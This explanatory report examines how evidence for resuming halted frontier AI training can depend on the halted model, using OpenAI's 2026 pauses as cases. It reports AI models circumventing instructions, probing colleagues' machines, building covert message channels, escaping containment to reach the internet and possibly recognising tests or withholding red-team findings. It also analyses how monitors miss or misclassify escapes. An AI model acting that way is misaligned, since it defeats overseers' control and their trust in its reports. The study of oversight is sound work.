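# Keeping the evidence for restarting frontier AI training independent of the halted model

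## Why evidence for restarting training may depend on the halted model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train these models in stages. A model first learns from a very large body of text and other data. It then goes through reinforcement learning (RL) runs, in which it attempts tasks and improves based on the scores it receives. Sometimes a model begins to look dangerous partway through training. It may become too good at breaking into computer systems for its developer's safeguards to be adequate, or it may escape the closed environment meant to contain it. The developer or an outside authority can then order a halt, which stops some or all of the model's training until the developer has met stated conditions. OpenAI halted training twice in 2026, and the company's *Pacing model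 development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the background to the August halt.

The decision whether to resume training rests on restart evidence, meaning the tests, analyses and arguments that the developer offers to show that continuing is safe. AI models now do part of this work and can write test questions, grade answers, investigate alarms and draft reports. If the halted model did any of it, the evidence may be circular, because trusting it requires already trusting the model in doubt. Four procedural rules are meant to prevent this. The developer can separate the people who produce research from those who judge it, keep some tests hidden from the model, let outside groups replicate the findings, and have people check the claims without AI help.

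### What a decision to resume has to establish

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, compared twelve published company policies and found conditions for halting development in eight. The conditions for restarting are brief. OpenAI's policy called for a halt at "Critical" capability, its highest level, until the company had specified matching safeguards. If a model needed stronger security than it had, Anthropic committed to pausing its training until the company had put a higher standard in place and established that the standard was sufficient for that model. Microsoft would wait until mitigation practices "evolve to meet the risk". Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, signatories proceed with development only if they determine that the systemic risks are acceptable. These texts date from 2025, and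 OpenAI was rewriting its policy by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Each of these clauses sets a condition for continuing training, but none specifies what would count as proof that the condition has been met or who may supply that proof.

The decision to restart training depends on at least two questions of fact. The first is what went wrong. A badly designed training task may have rewarded the alarming behaviour, or the behaviour may come from a broader tendency in the model. The second is whether the remedy works. This is hard to establish because retraining can either remove a tendency or merely stop the model from displaying it in tests, and the model's test behaviour looks the same in both cases. Somebody also has to judge how much remaining risk is acceptable.

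Training also changes the model. The evidence describes the model at the time of the halt, but the decision concerns the model that the next RL run will produce. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) argues generally that when a model, its tools or its environment changes, the adequacy of the controls should be reassessed. A case for restarting therefore has to cover the next stretch of training too, including what would trigger another stop.

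### The coordinated pausing proposal of 2023

An early and detailed account of how a halt might end came in September 2023 from Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*. The two researchers, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, were asking what developers should do when a test finds a dangerous capability. Their answer had five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
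2. Whenever a model fails, its developer pauses further training of that model, pauses work on similar models and holds back related research.
3. Other developers receive notice of the finding and pause their own similar work.
4. The developer, perhaps with outside help, analyses the capability and puts adequate safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only if they reach certain safety thresholds.

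Alaga and Schuett saw the thresholds for stopping and resuming as closely linked. They thought it might make sense to set the bar for resuming higher, with more demanding and more varied tests than those the model had failed. Their scheme has four versions, which differ in who decides whether training can resume. If pausing is voluntary, each developer decides for itself. If developers sign a contract with one another, they decide together. A single auditor working for all of them could decide, and under a legal requirement a regulator would do so on an auditor's recommendation. They found the shared auditor particularly promising and wanted the law to require pausing eventually.

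They acknowledged leaving much open. They proposed no thresholds and no measure of when two models are similar enough that a failure in one should stop work on the other. They also did not define when a developer understands a capability well enough or which precautions are adequate. They wrote that whoever decides will likely need discretion.

Their main worry about the evidence was that developers might train models to pass the tests. To guard against this, they suggested private test sets, partly secret methods and long evaluations that involve people at several stages. They also wanted a third party to oversee the investigation, and mentioned extra auditors who could replicate the results. These proposals outline some of the later rules. But the five steps give work to developers, auditors and regulators, and treat the model as the thing being tested. That was fairly accurate in 2023,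 when the usual example was a small outside team testing GPT-4 and Claude. The steps include no rule for a halted model that has helped with the analysis in step four. One of the repairs they listed, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, even uses an AI system to supply the judgements from which the model learns.

The coordination did not happen in the form they imagined. OpenAI paused alone in August 2026, and Anthropic argued, according to Axios, that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause. By then the companies had settled on the milder word "pacing". In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for pacing through collective action among the labs and government intervention. On 1 December, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) described another OpenAI proposal, for shared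 thresholds at which developers would have to show adequate safeguards before continuing. The proposal does not specify where the threshold lies or how a developer would pass the check, and step five left roughly the same questions open in 2023.

### The safety case

The form of the argument has become clearer than its content. Developers increasingly talk of presenting it as a safety case, a type of document long used in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its objectives define "safe enough". In one illustration, a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of an event that kills at least a thousand people is unacceptable. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence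 supports the arguments, and the scope states the conditions under which all of this holds. The writer of the safety case bears the burden of proof, and readers are to assume that the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise.

Normally, the developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker, such as the board of directors or a regulator, acts on it. The reviewer is typically an independent third party, but Buhl and colleagues allow for an internal one. They also note that one body, such as a regulator, sometimes both reviews and decides.

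An independent reviewer at the second stage does not fix a defect introduced at the first. The reviewer can confirm that the conclusion follows from the test results but may never learn that the halted model graded the tests. In the proposed scheme, a safety case includes a detailed explanation of how the developer produced the evidence, and a list of every model that handled the evidence would belong there. But critics of safety cases in other industries have long complained that they give false assurance because they are hard to write well and hard to review, and there is little empirical evidence on how well they work.

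OpenAI has adopted the idea in part. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues, and called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to the Chinese financial journalist 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, once the documentation is complete, another team member looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run.

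### Four routes from the model to the evidence

Evidence for restarting depends most directly on the halted model when the model helps produce it. A developer might ask the model to work out why an earlier version misbehaved, to code the experiments, or to generate the data for retraining. Any mistake or omission is then in the evidence before a judge sees it. This is close to current practice. By 卜's account, OpenAI's guidelines recommend using AI agents to find and repair faulty RL environments, the tasks and scoring systems in which models train. Such work calls for caution. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports of unexpected or concerning model behaviour over the previous six months, and The Irish Times' *‘You do not answer to corporations or governments’* (2026) reported that OpenAI's systems had hidden errors.

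Whoever produces the research should not also judge it. *Safe AI Evaluation* describes a version of this rule in which an independent team reviews the developer's evidence and can ask for more tests. It also notes that an AI agent can take part in an evaluation either as its subject or as an aid to the evaluators. A halted model should not do both. Separating these roles also requires records of how the halted model was used, because without them nobody can tell which evidence to discard. According to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI wants its training process to make it easy to identify every downstream use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or scoring, and to undo the effects where necessary.

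A model can also affect its results by recognising that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It may have seen the questions, or close copies of them, during training, or the setting may look artificial. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026), named after the car software that detected emissions tests, argues that once a model has trained on material close to a benchmark, its score reflects both skill at the task and skill at spotting the test, and existing data cannot separate the two. The paper also calls every safety evaluation suspect. That is a strong conclusion given the acknowledged methodological caveats in its evidence, but the point about mixed scores doesn't depend on it. Agents add to the problem because they can revise their strategy for a better score within a single run, as *Safe AI Evaluation* points out, whereas a conventional program that fails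 a test stays the same until a person changes it.

Held-out tests, in which the testers keep the questions and scoring from the model and the people who train it, address the problem of a model that has seen the material before. They are less effective against a model that can tell from the style of a task that it is being watched. OpenAI's guidelines treat this ability as something for developers to track separately.

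Grading is a third way the halted model can influence the evidence. Agent runs can produce logs too long for a team to read in bulk, so developers have other models do much of the scoring and monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's classifiers monitor the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which review the agent's actions and reasoning. Likely violations of critical security boundaries then go to human teams. If the investigator is the halted model, or a close relative with the same training data, it may miss the same problems the halted model does.

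*AgenticEval* (2025) presents a system of AI agents that write safety tests, judge the answers and devise harder tests in response. The paper calls the trustworthiness of an AI judge a fundamental challenge, and addresses it by replacing open-ended judgement with explicit criteria that the judge applies mechanically. This leaves less room for bias in the verdict, but someone still has to confirm that the criteria are sound.

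*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (2026) describes an AI auditor that checks whether another model's decisions are defensible under written rules. The paper offers four replies to the worry that the auditor is measuring its own preferences. One is that the auditor found about 80% of the other model's apparent misses defensible. This is weak support, since an auditor that shared the other model's leanings would also tend to approve its decisions. A better reply is that people assessed cases without the auditor's help, and their verdicts correlated with its classifications at 0.66. This shows real agreement but also a good deal of disagreement, and the comparison was possible only because people had assessed the cases separately.

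The corresponding rule is outside replication, in which a group independent of the developer repeats the finding, ideally with its own graders. If the group uses the developer's grading model, it will reproduce the developer's mistakes along with the results.

The last way the evidence may depend on the halted model is through summaries. The executives who decide on a restart will not read the raw logs, and may not read the full technical report. In *AgenticEval*, an "Analyst" agent writes the final safety report from all rounds of testing. Such a summary can omit the one transcript that mattered even if every sentence in it is correct. Reading the model's written reasoning does not reliably solve this problem. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted research, some of it from Anthropic, showing that such reasoning does not always reflect a model's actual motives.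 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told the magazine that the company knew of the risk and had designed its training to minimise it.

Human-only review is meant to close this route. People check the important claims against the original records without help from any AI, or at least without help from the halted model or related models. This requires the records to be intact. 卜 reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for tamper-proof storage of agents' interactions during RL training, evaluation and internal use, and would let employees apply to see the originals during an investigation.

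### Independence from the model and from the company

A company has its own reasons for wanting a restart, regardless of what its model does. A panel of employees who read every transcript by hand would be independent of the model but still entirely dependent on the company. An outside laboratory would be independent of the company, but if it scored the same transcripts with a grader built on the halted model, its results would depend on that model.

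The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) reported that two staff members raised concerns months before OpenAI's models escaped their test environments, and that executives told them the tests had to move quickly so that the models could come out on time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also keeps decisions about safeguards within the company. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the outcome. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, objected that OpenAI's own employees had decided how quickly to resume training and evaluating the same models after only partial repairs.

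Internal reviewers also need to feel able to say no, because a dissent report is of little use if its author is afraid of losing their job. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, told the company's oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. One of the three had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. They acknowledge that their account is one side of a disputed story.

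Having outside assessors work on the company's premises is one attempt at a compromise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first such assessors. The four rules differ in the kind of independence they can provide.

| Rule | Independent of the model? | Independent of the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Separating producers from judges | Only if the judges do not use the halted model either | No, if both teams report to the same executives |
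| Held-out tests | Yes, while the questions stay secret and the model does not recognise the setting | Only if an outsider writes and keeps them |
| Outside replication | Only if the outsiders use their own graders and data | Largely, depending on who pays and who controls access |
| Human-only review | Yes for the review itself, though the material under review may still come from the model | Only if the reviewers come from outside |

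### What a second test is worth

The calculation below uses invented inputs to show how much harm a shared error can do. A shared error is a mistake that two checks both make because they rely on the same model, data, tools or people.

Suppose that at the time of the halt there is a 20% chance that the model is unsafe. A test passes 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is unsafe becomes

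(0.20 × 0.20) ÷ (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.04 ÷ 0.80 = 5%.

Now the developer runs a second test with the same pass rates. If its errors are independent of the first test's, an unsafe model that passed the first still has only a 20% chance of passing the second. But suppose both tests use the same grading model, and an unsafe model that passed the first passes the second 80% of the time. Safe models still pass 95% of the time. The arithmetic is easiest to follow with 1,000 models in this position.

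| Stage | Unsafe models remaining | Safe models remaining | Chance that a remaining model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 200 | 800 | 200 ÷ 1,000 = 20% |
| After one pass | 40 | 760 | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |
| After a second, independent pass | 8 | 722 | 8 ÷ 730 ≈ 1.1% |
| After a second pass with shared error | 32 | 722 | 32 ÷ 754 ≈ 4.2% |

Treating two passes as independent would give a risk of 1.1%, when the correct figure is 4.2%, nearly four times as high. After the first pass, it would take about nine shared-error passes to lower the estimated risk as much as one independent pass would. This assumes the 80% rate never rises, which is generous, because the unsafe models that remain are the ones best able to fool the grader. If the rate reached 95%, the same as for safe models, another pass would provide no information.

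The initial estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe also matters, and a halt is a reason to set it high. If that estimate is 50%, passing one test lowers it to about 17%. Passing a second, independent test lowers it to about 4%, but passing a second test with the shared error lowers it only to 15%.

To replace the invented 80% with a measured rate, a developer would need models it knows to be unsafe, such as ones it has deliberately trained to misbehave. It could then check what fraction of the unsafe models that pass one test also pass the other.

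## OpenAI's 2026 training pauses and how they ended

OpenAI stopped parts of its frontier work several times in 2026, and each time it decided for itself when to restart. It halted training twice, first after an incident in July and then in September. Earlier in the summer, it had cut off its staff's access to one model and interrupted a set of cybersecurity evaluations. Some of the stops overlapped.

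| When (2026) | What stopped | How it restarted |
|---|---|---|
| Early summer | Staff access to a model built for very long tasks | Limited access returned several weeks before 20 July |
| From 4 July | Cybersecurity evaluations, after an outage | Evaluations were running again by 8 July |
| From late July | Frontier models running code or using internet tools in research clusters | One workload at a time over the following weeks |
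| Two weeks between the July incident and 18 August | RL training of the latest models intended for release | Smaller-scale training resumed under stricter controls |
| Until 28 August | The largest planned RL run | The run began again on 28 August |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Training resumed without the model that caused the halt |

### The long-running model and the replay test

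In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company had built the model to work alone for very long periods and was giving staff limited access to it. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model then did things that the company's tests had not caught. Staff told it to post the results of one task only on Slack, but it spent an hour getting around restrictions to publish them on a public code-sharing site, as the benchmark's instructions asked. In another task, it tried to get other systems' private solutions. OpenAI then paused access to the model.

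OpenAI turned these failures into new tests. It found that its models lost track of their instructions during long sessions, and trained this model to remember them. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can together lead to something nobody would approve. The monitor can pause the session, and the user then decides whether the model may continue.

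To find out whether this was enough, OpenAI ran a replay test. It took a small set of internal environments in which the model had misbehaved, added the new safeguards and ran the model again. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, meaning actions that went against what OpenAI or the user wanted. OpenAI judged all the missed actions to be low-severity and restored limited access. On 20 July, several weeks later, it reported that it had seen no serious circumvention since.

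This was a sensible check that the safeguards worked on failures OpenAI already knew about. It is much weaker evidence about new failures, because OpenAI had learned from those same incidents when it built the safeguards and did not report keeping any back for the test. It also did not report how many environments it replayed or how many actions the safeguards caught and missed.

A small set of replays can't rule out a high miss rate. If the model misbehaved in 20 independent replays and the monitor missed nothing serious, the true rate of serious misses could still be about 14%, because a monitor with that rate would have no serious misses in 20 cases about one time in twenty (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 replays without a serious miss. Only replays in which the model misbehaves count, and OpenAI acknowledged that the model did not always misbehave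 again, partly because of randomness and partly because the reconstruction was imperfect.

The severity ratings are also debatable. In one missed case, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. In another, it explored other machines for no good reason and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees. "Low severity" may be a fair description of the results, but both cases look worse as evidence of what the model tends to do.

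OpenAI produced and judged this evidence itself, and named no outside reviewer. The model was only the subject of the test. OpenAI did not identify the model behind the monitor, so outsiders cannot tell how likely it was to share the tested model's blind spots. The clean record after access returned has a similar weakness, because it may omit actions the monitor missed.

The newsletter writer thezvi credited OpenAI for pausing and for describing the episode in detail, but argued that the basic problem remained, because the model would still get around its instructions when this helped it finish a task. On this view, better memory and closer monitoring reduce the number of incidents but don't remove the tendency.

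### The evaluations that resumed in July

While staff were using the long-running model again, OpenAI decided more quickly to resume work elsewhere. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that on 4 July, heavy activity by AI agents knocked out an internal service that supplied software packages to test environments. The security team opened an incident the next day, blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and later rebuilt the service. Cybersecurity evaluations then resumed.

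The agents had been using the service to exchange messages and reach the internet without OpenAI's permission. An internal team had seen signs of both in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. By 8 July the agents had built a new message board, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

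The case for resuming training was based on the repair of the service. The repair was good evidence that OpenAI had closed the known weakness, but it didn't show why agents had overloaded the service. An independent reviewer who received only the July incident file might well have approved the restart too, because the most important observation was six weeks old and was held by another team. OpenAI was still reviewing how this had happened when it published its account on 26 August.

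The replay test could not have prevented this either. It covered staff use of one model with new safeguards on, whereas in the July evaluations OpenAI ran other models with reduced safeguards to measure their capabilities.

### The August pause

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way to run code, then worked through the affected workloads one by one. It also paused RL training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and held back its largest planned RL run for longer. OpenAI announced these measures on 18 August. Fortune reported that other research and work on customer products continued.

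OpenAI had a separate reason to slow down. On 7 August it disclosed that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a halt after a Critical rating until the company has specified matching safeguards.

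The stop was partial. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development and pause internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. OpenAI said these measures would let development continue safely. By 18 August, some Astra training and evaluations met the new requirements and were running, while many others waited to move to more secure environments. Safety and alignment work moved first. Much of the restart therefore happened one workload at a time, and outsiders had no single decision to examine.

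#### What the monitoring costs

OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest until August, when it extended monitoring to all RL training and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its flagship at the time. For Astra, it monitored all use with tools. The system is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, they are required to pause the activity.

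OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. Inference is the computing a model does to produce its output. The 20% does not apply to the computing that RL training uses to update the model. If inference made up half of a run's compute and OpenAI monitored all of it, monitoring would add about 10% to the total. Fortune described the figure as an additional 20% burden on "aspects of training", which readers could easily mistake for 20% of all training compute.

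The estimate leaves out the engineering work and the delays, which OpenAI said had come at "great cost". It is also small compared with some expectations. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said he would not be surprised if testing raised the computing needed to develop a model tenfold (Zinner, 2026, *What Would It Take to Restart?*). Nvidia sells that computing power, so Huang has a financial interest in how much is needed.

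Almost all of the 20% goes to AI systems that monitor other AI systems. OpenAI did not name the models that act as investigators. A model closely related to the one it monitors might be a poor investigator, however much computing it used. OpenAI expected models to take over most security work soon, including defence against other models. It was already investing in automation that would use its models to attack its containment continuously in simulations.

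#### The evidence behind the restart of 28 August

The large RL run resumed on 28 August. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026), published four days later, that new safety and security requirements were now in place. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. It gave few details of how it had verified the requirements for the large run, and most of its published results were about Astra, which it now rated Critical and considered safe enough to release.

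OpenAI ran a honeypot test, which offers a model a tempting way to cheat and records whether the model takes it. It built the test from the hardest tasks in the cybersecurity evaluation that had led to the July break-in. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also tested what Astra did after an automatic reviewer refused an action, and reported that it never tried to circumvent the reviewer.

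These differences are large and concern the kind of behaviour that had caused the trouble in July. But the tests covered a model that existed in August. The held-back runs were for future versions of Astra, so the decision was about what further training would produce.

The honeypot results also depend on Astra not recognising the honeypots as tests, because a model that did would also have scored zero. OpenAI addressed a similar problem when it measured Astra's hacking skill. Astra had scored 100% on a public benchmark but might have seen the material in training, so OpenAI built a new set from 20 more recently disclosed vulnerabilities. It described no such precaution for the honeypots, and no check on whether Astra had identified them as tests.

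OpenAI's monitoring relies heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, and there is some reason to doubt how well this worked for Astra. In their October letter, Korbak and colleagues wrote that Korbak had worked on finding the root cause of a drop in "monitorability" in Astra-class models, meaning how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning. OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September don't mention this drop, though the company may have discovered it later.

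OpenAI did not name the people who approved the restart. The security company CrowdStrike advised on OpenAI's investigation of the July incident, and METR and Redwood Research published an independent investigation on 26 August. Both investigations covered the incident, but the restart two days later was OpenAI's own decision.

### The September pause

The next failure came on 20 September, about three weeks after the restart, when an OpenAI research model working on a task in a closed environment found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. Zinner, drawing on OpenAI's incident report, recounts that the monitoring system raised an alert in under 15 minutes and that a staff member was investigating three minutes later. The automatic stop failed, and staff were confused about whether to end the run themselves. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

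OpenAI's report summarised two of the assumptions in its safety case for this work: that the model could not reach the live internet, and that the monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The first turned out to be false. The monitoring did detect this attempt, but OpenAI's review of the logs found other internet requests that the monitor had rated as less serious than they were. In some cases it had classified a model as not having reached the internet because the model had obtained nothing useful.

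Such a mistake is dangerous in restart evidence because, if the developer counts escapes by the monitor's alerts, each misclassified escape makes the containment look better. People reading the original network logs found the error, but a second automated check that applied the same test for useful information would have repeated it.

OpenAI stopped training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Before restarting, it planned to confirm that it had closed the gap, add two independent layers of blocking, improve its detection of suspicious traffic and test the new alerts. It also planned more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It was vaguer about why the run had continued after the alert, writing only that it was "addressing these operational gaps".

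OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved. This made the restart easier to justify, because OpenAI had to show that its containment would hold against whatever a new run produced, rather than that the halted model was safe. But according to OpenAI, the training had already penalised the behaviour correctly and the model had done it anyway. A new model trained with the same penalties could behave in the same way, so the case for restarting depended almost entirely on containment and monitoring.

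#### Using the strongest models to attack the containment

Training resumed on 1 October. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had moved its frontier models into offline environments and used large amounts of computing to have its strongest models red-team the boundaries. The red-teaming models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that OpenAI had meant to isolate.

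This is the clearest case in 2026 of OpenAI's own models helping to produce the evidence for a restart. The pause covered the company's most capable models, and the attackers were its strongest models, so some of the attackers were probably among those paused. If OpenAI kept strictly to its stop on tool use, the attackers may instead have been a step less capable than the models they stood in for. Either way, the evidence is weaker because the attackers might have concealed a flaw or been unable to find it.

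How much this matters depends on what the agents report. If an agent finds a hole, engineers can reproduce the attack and repair the weakness without having to trust the agent. But a report of no holes could mean that the containment is sound, that the agent missed something, or that it held back on purpose. OpenAI's red-teaming gave it real flaws to fix, which was useful whatever the agents' motives. A final round without findings would be less convincing evidence that the containment is sound. Engineers could test how informative such a round is by planting a few flaws and counting how many the agents reported, although an agent that recognised the planted flaws could report those and withhold the others.

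In November, OpenAI published further changes. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides safeguards between research, use inside the company and public release. Training takes place offline, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). For research workloads, a central mechanism can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. But in September, most of the two and a half hours had passed before anyone gave that order. The automatic stop is the more relevant fix because it needs no order, provided that the monitor detects the escape.

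### The safety-case guidelines of 28 September

OpenAI published its guidelines for safety cases while this training was still stopped. It wanted structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continued. The documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. 卜 gives the fullest account of who has to do what.

The guidelines require a dissent report, in which someone other than the safety case's authors must challenge it and estimate the risk separately. This is the guidelines' clearest separation between producing evidence and judging it. But the dissenter still works for the company and starts from the authors' evidence. The rule mentions no duty to run new tests and no limit on the AI tools the dissenter may use. If the authors and the dissenter both used the halted model to analyse the logs, their risk estimates could be wrong for the same reason.

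The head of safety, the chief scientist and a head of research or research vice-president each hold a veto, so any one of them can stop a run even if the others want it to go ahead. 凤凰网 reports that the senior leaders in charge of a run, such as heads of research and research vice-presidents, are also responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and that this counts in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take safety seriously, but it also means that someone who answers for the quality of the safety case may help decide whether it is good enough. The head of safety is more detached from production, but all the reviewers work for the company.

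Internal oversight bodies, such as the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, can see the safety case, and auditors receive enough access to check that its claims are valid. The auditor access clause could bring in outside judges, but on 卜's account it does not settle who appoints the auditors, whether they must be independent of OpenAI, or what happens if they disagree with its leaders. Auditors would need a veto to prevent a bad restart rather than only expose it.

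A tamper-proof archive of agents' interactions doesn't separate whoever produces the evidence from whoever judges it, but judges need the archive to check a summary against the original records. During an investigation, employees can apply for those records and for samples of the misaligned model's output. OpenAI still controls the archive and decides who may read it. The missed warning from May also shows that storing records well isn't enough, because the people deciding in July did not know there was anything to look for.

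The clause on tracing and undoing a misaligned model's influence deals most directly with circularity. Suppose model A graded the answers from which model B learned, and A later proves untrustworthy. The developer can find A's grades and have another grader redo the work. Repairing B is harder because it may need retraining from an earlier version. The clause takes effect only after someone has concluded that A is misaligned, so it does not stop a developer from using a model under suspicion to prepare the case for that model's return.

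A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This would not have stopped the run on 20 September, because a person acknowledged that alert within minutes. Under another provision, a prepared plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect at once when a new problem could invalidate the safety case. That provision would have applied, because the safety case assumed the model could not reach the internet, and it did.

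After a serious incident, researchers look for the root cause by experiment. They might repeat the training with one element removed, or sample the model's behaviour again to see how often the problem recurs. This goes further than the July repairs, which came before anyone had explained the agents' activity. OpenAI is to tell affected third parties as soon as possible and publish its findings after the investigation. In 卜's account, publication is not a condition for restarting, so training could resume before outsiders see the evidence.

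OpenAI described the guidelines as a work in progress that it was still putting into practice. By 5 October, a week after the guidelines appeared, it had dismissed Korbak and colleagues. Their complaint about fear among the remaining staff is directly relevant to the dissent report.

### The unpublished standard for resuming

The Preparedness Framework's condition for resuming is also circular. OpenAI must stop until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but OpenAI decides what that standard requires, chooses the safeguards and judges whether they are good enough. If it had not published the standard before the halt, outsiders could see it follow the whole procedure and still not know how demanding the standard was. This problem would remain even if no AI model had helped produce or assess the evidence.

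The earlier decision about the long-running model had the same defect. OpenAI concluded that limited access could return after safeguards had caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, but it had not announced beforehand how many they needed to catch. A developer that sets the pass mark after seeing the results can choose one that the results meet.

Leaving some room for judgement is defensible. OpenAI had never designated a model Critical before Astra, and the two agents' escapes exposed weaknesses that its tests had missed. A precise list of requirements written in 2025 might have omitted the ones that mattered most in 2026. A company could still publish its requirements during a halt, before running the final tests, and explain any later change.

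By the end of November, OpenAI had since published a good deal about its monitoring rules, its failures, the contents of a safety case and its approach to containment. Most of this material describes which safeguards OpenAI uses, but not how well a safeguard must perform before training may resume. The September guidelines, as 卜 describes them, require an estimate of the risk but set no level at which reviewers must refuse.

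In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the July incident, argued that AI companies' safety claims are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. She thought it was often hard to tell whether training had made a model better behaved or had taught it to do well on alignment benchmarks. She therefore wanted companies and outside investigators to publish far more of the underlying evidence, so that other scientists could reach their own conclusions and judge the evaluators too. She accepted that trade secrets would limit this, and acknowledged that METR had not released the prompts or code behind its own report.

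For the August restart, her proposal would call for OpenAI to publish the honeypot transcripts, the number of trials and enough about Astra's training to show whether it had practised on similar tasks. Publishing some of that material would make the test useless for later models, because the test would no longer be secret. OpenAI could show that material to a few outside assessors instead, but then the public would have to trust the assessors. For now, AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents, as Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*.

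### The proposal for shared checks

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on common conditions for continuing. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the company's founders, co-signed the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to keep building more capable AI but limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would face a safety check at each of a series of thresholds, and the limits could change as confidence in safety improved and people's own capabilities grew.

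The argument was partly commercial, because a lab that pauses alone can lose ground to its competitors. OpenAI said its own pause had this effect. If several labs applied the same rules, each would know what the others had to do before continuing. Shared rules would also ease the conflict of interest inside a company, since the executives reviewing a restart would have less reason to worry about a rival that had never stopped.

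OpenAI wanted the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model. That is a sensible place to begin because the company's other safeguards depend heavily on monitoring, and the September monitor misread some of the escapes it saw. OpenAI suggested using perplexity alongside other tests to help decide when a model has reached a threshold, and it published how its own models' scores had changed over time.

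Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the *N* successive pieces of a text the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*).

A score of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. Lower scores are better. The measure takes little compute and doesn't need a grading model, so it avoids one source of shared error. To compare scores, labs would have to use the same unseen text and adjust for differences in how their models split it into tokens.

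Perplexity is a less suitable measure for the 2026 halts because it mainly tracks what a model learns from large amounts of text at the start of training, whereas OpenAI's pauses concerned RL. An RL run can make a model much more persistent, or better at finding flaws in software, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A threshold based mainly on perplexity might miss the changes that led OpenAI to stop. The company acknowledges that perplexity is not enough by planning to use other tests as well.

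A threshold of this kind would also only determine when scrutiny begins. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* pointed out that the score would not show whether human monitoring of the model is good enough to justify continuing. An agreement would have to name the reviewers and specify who can require a pause.

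## Anthropic's experiment with AI-run alignment research

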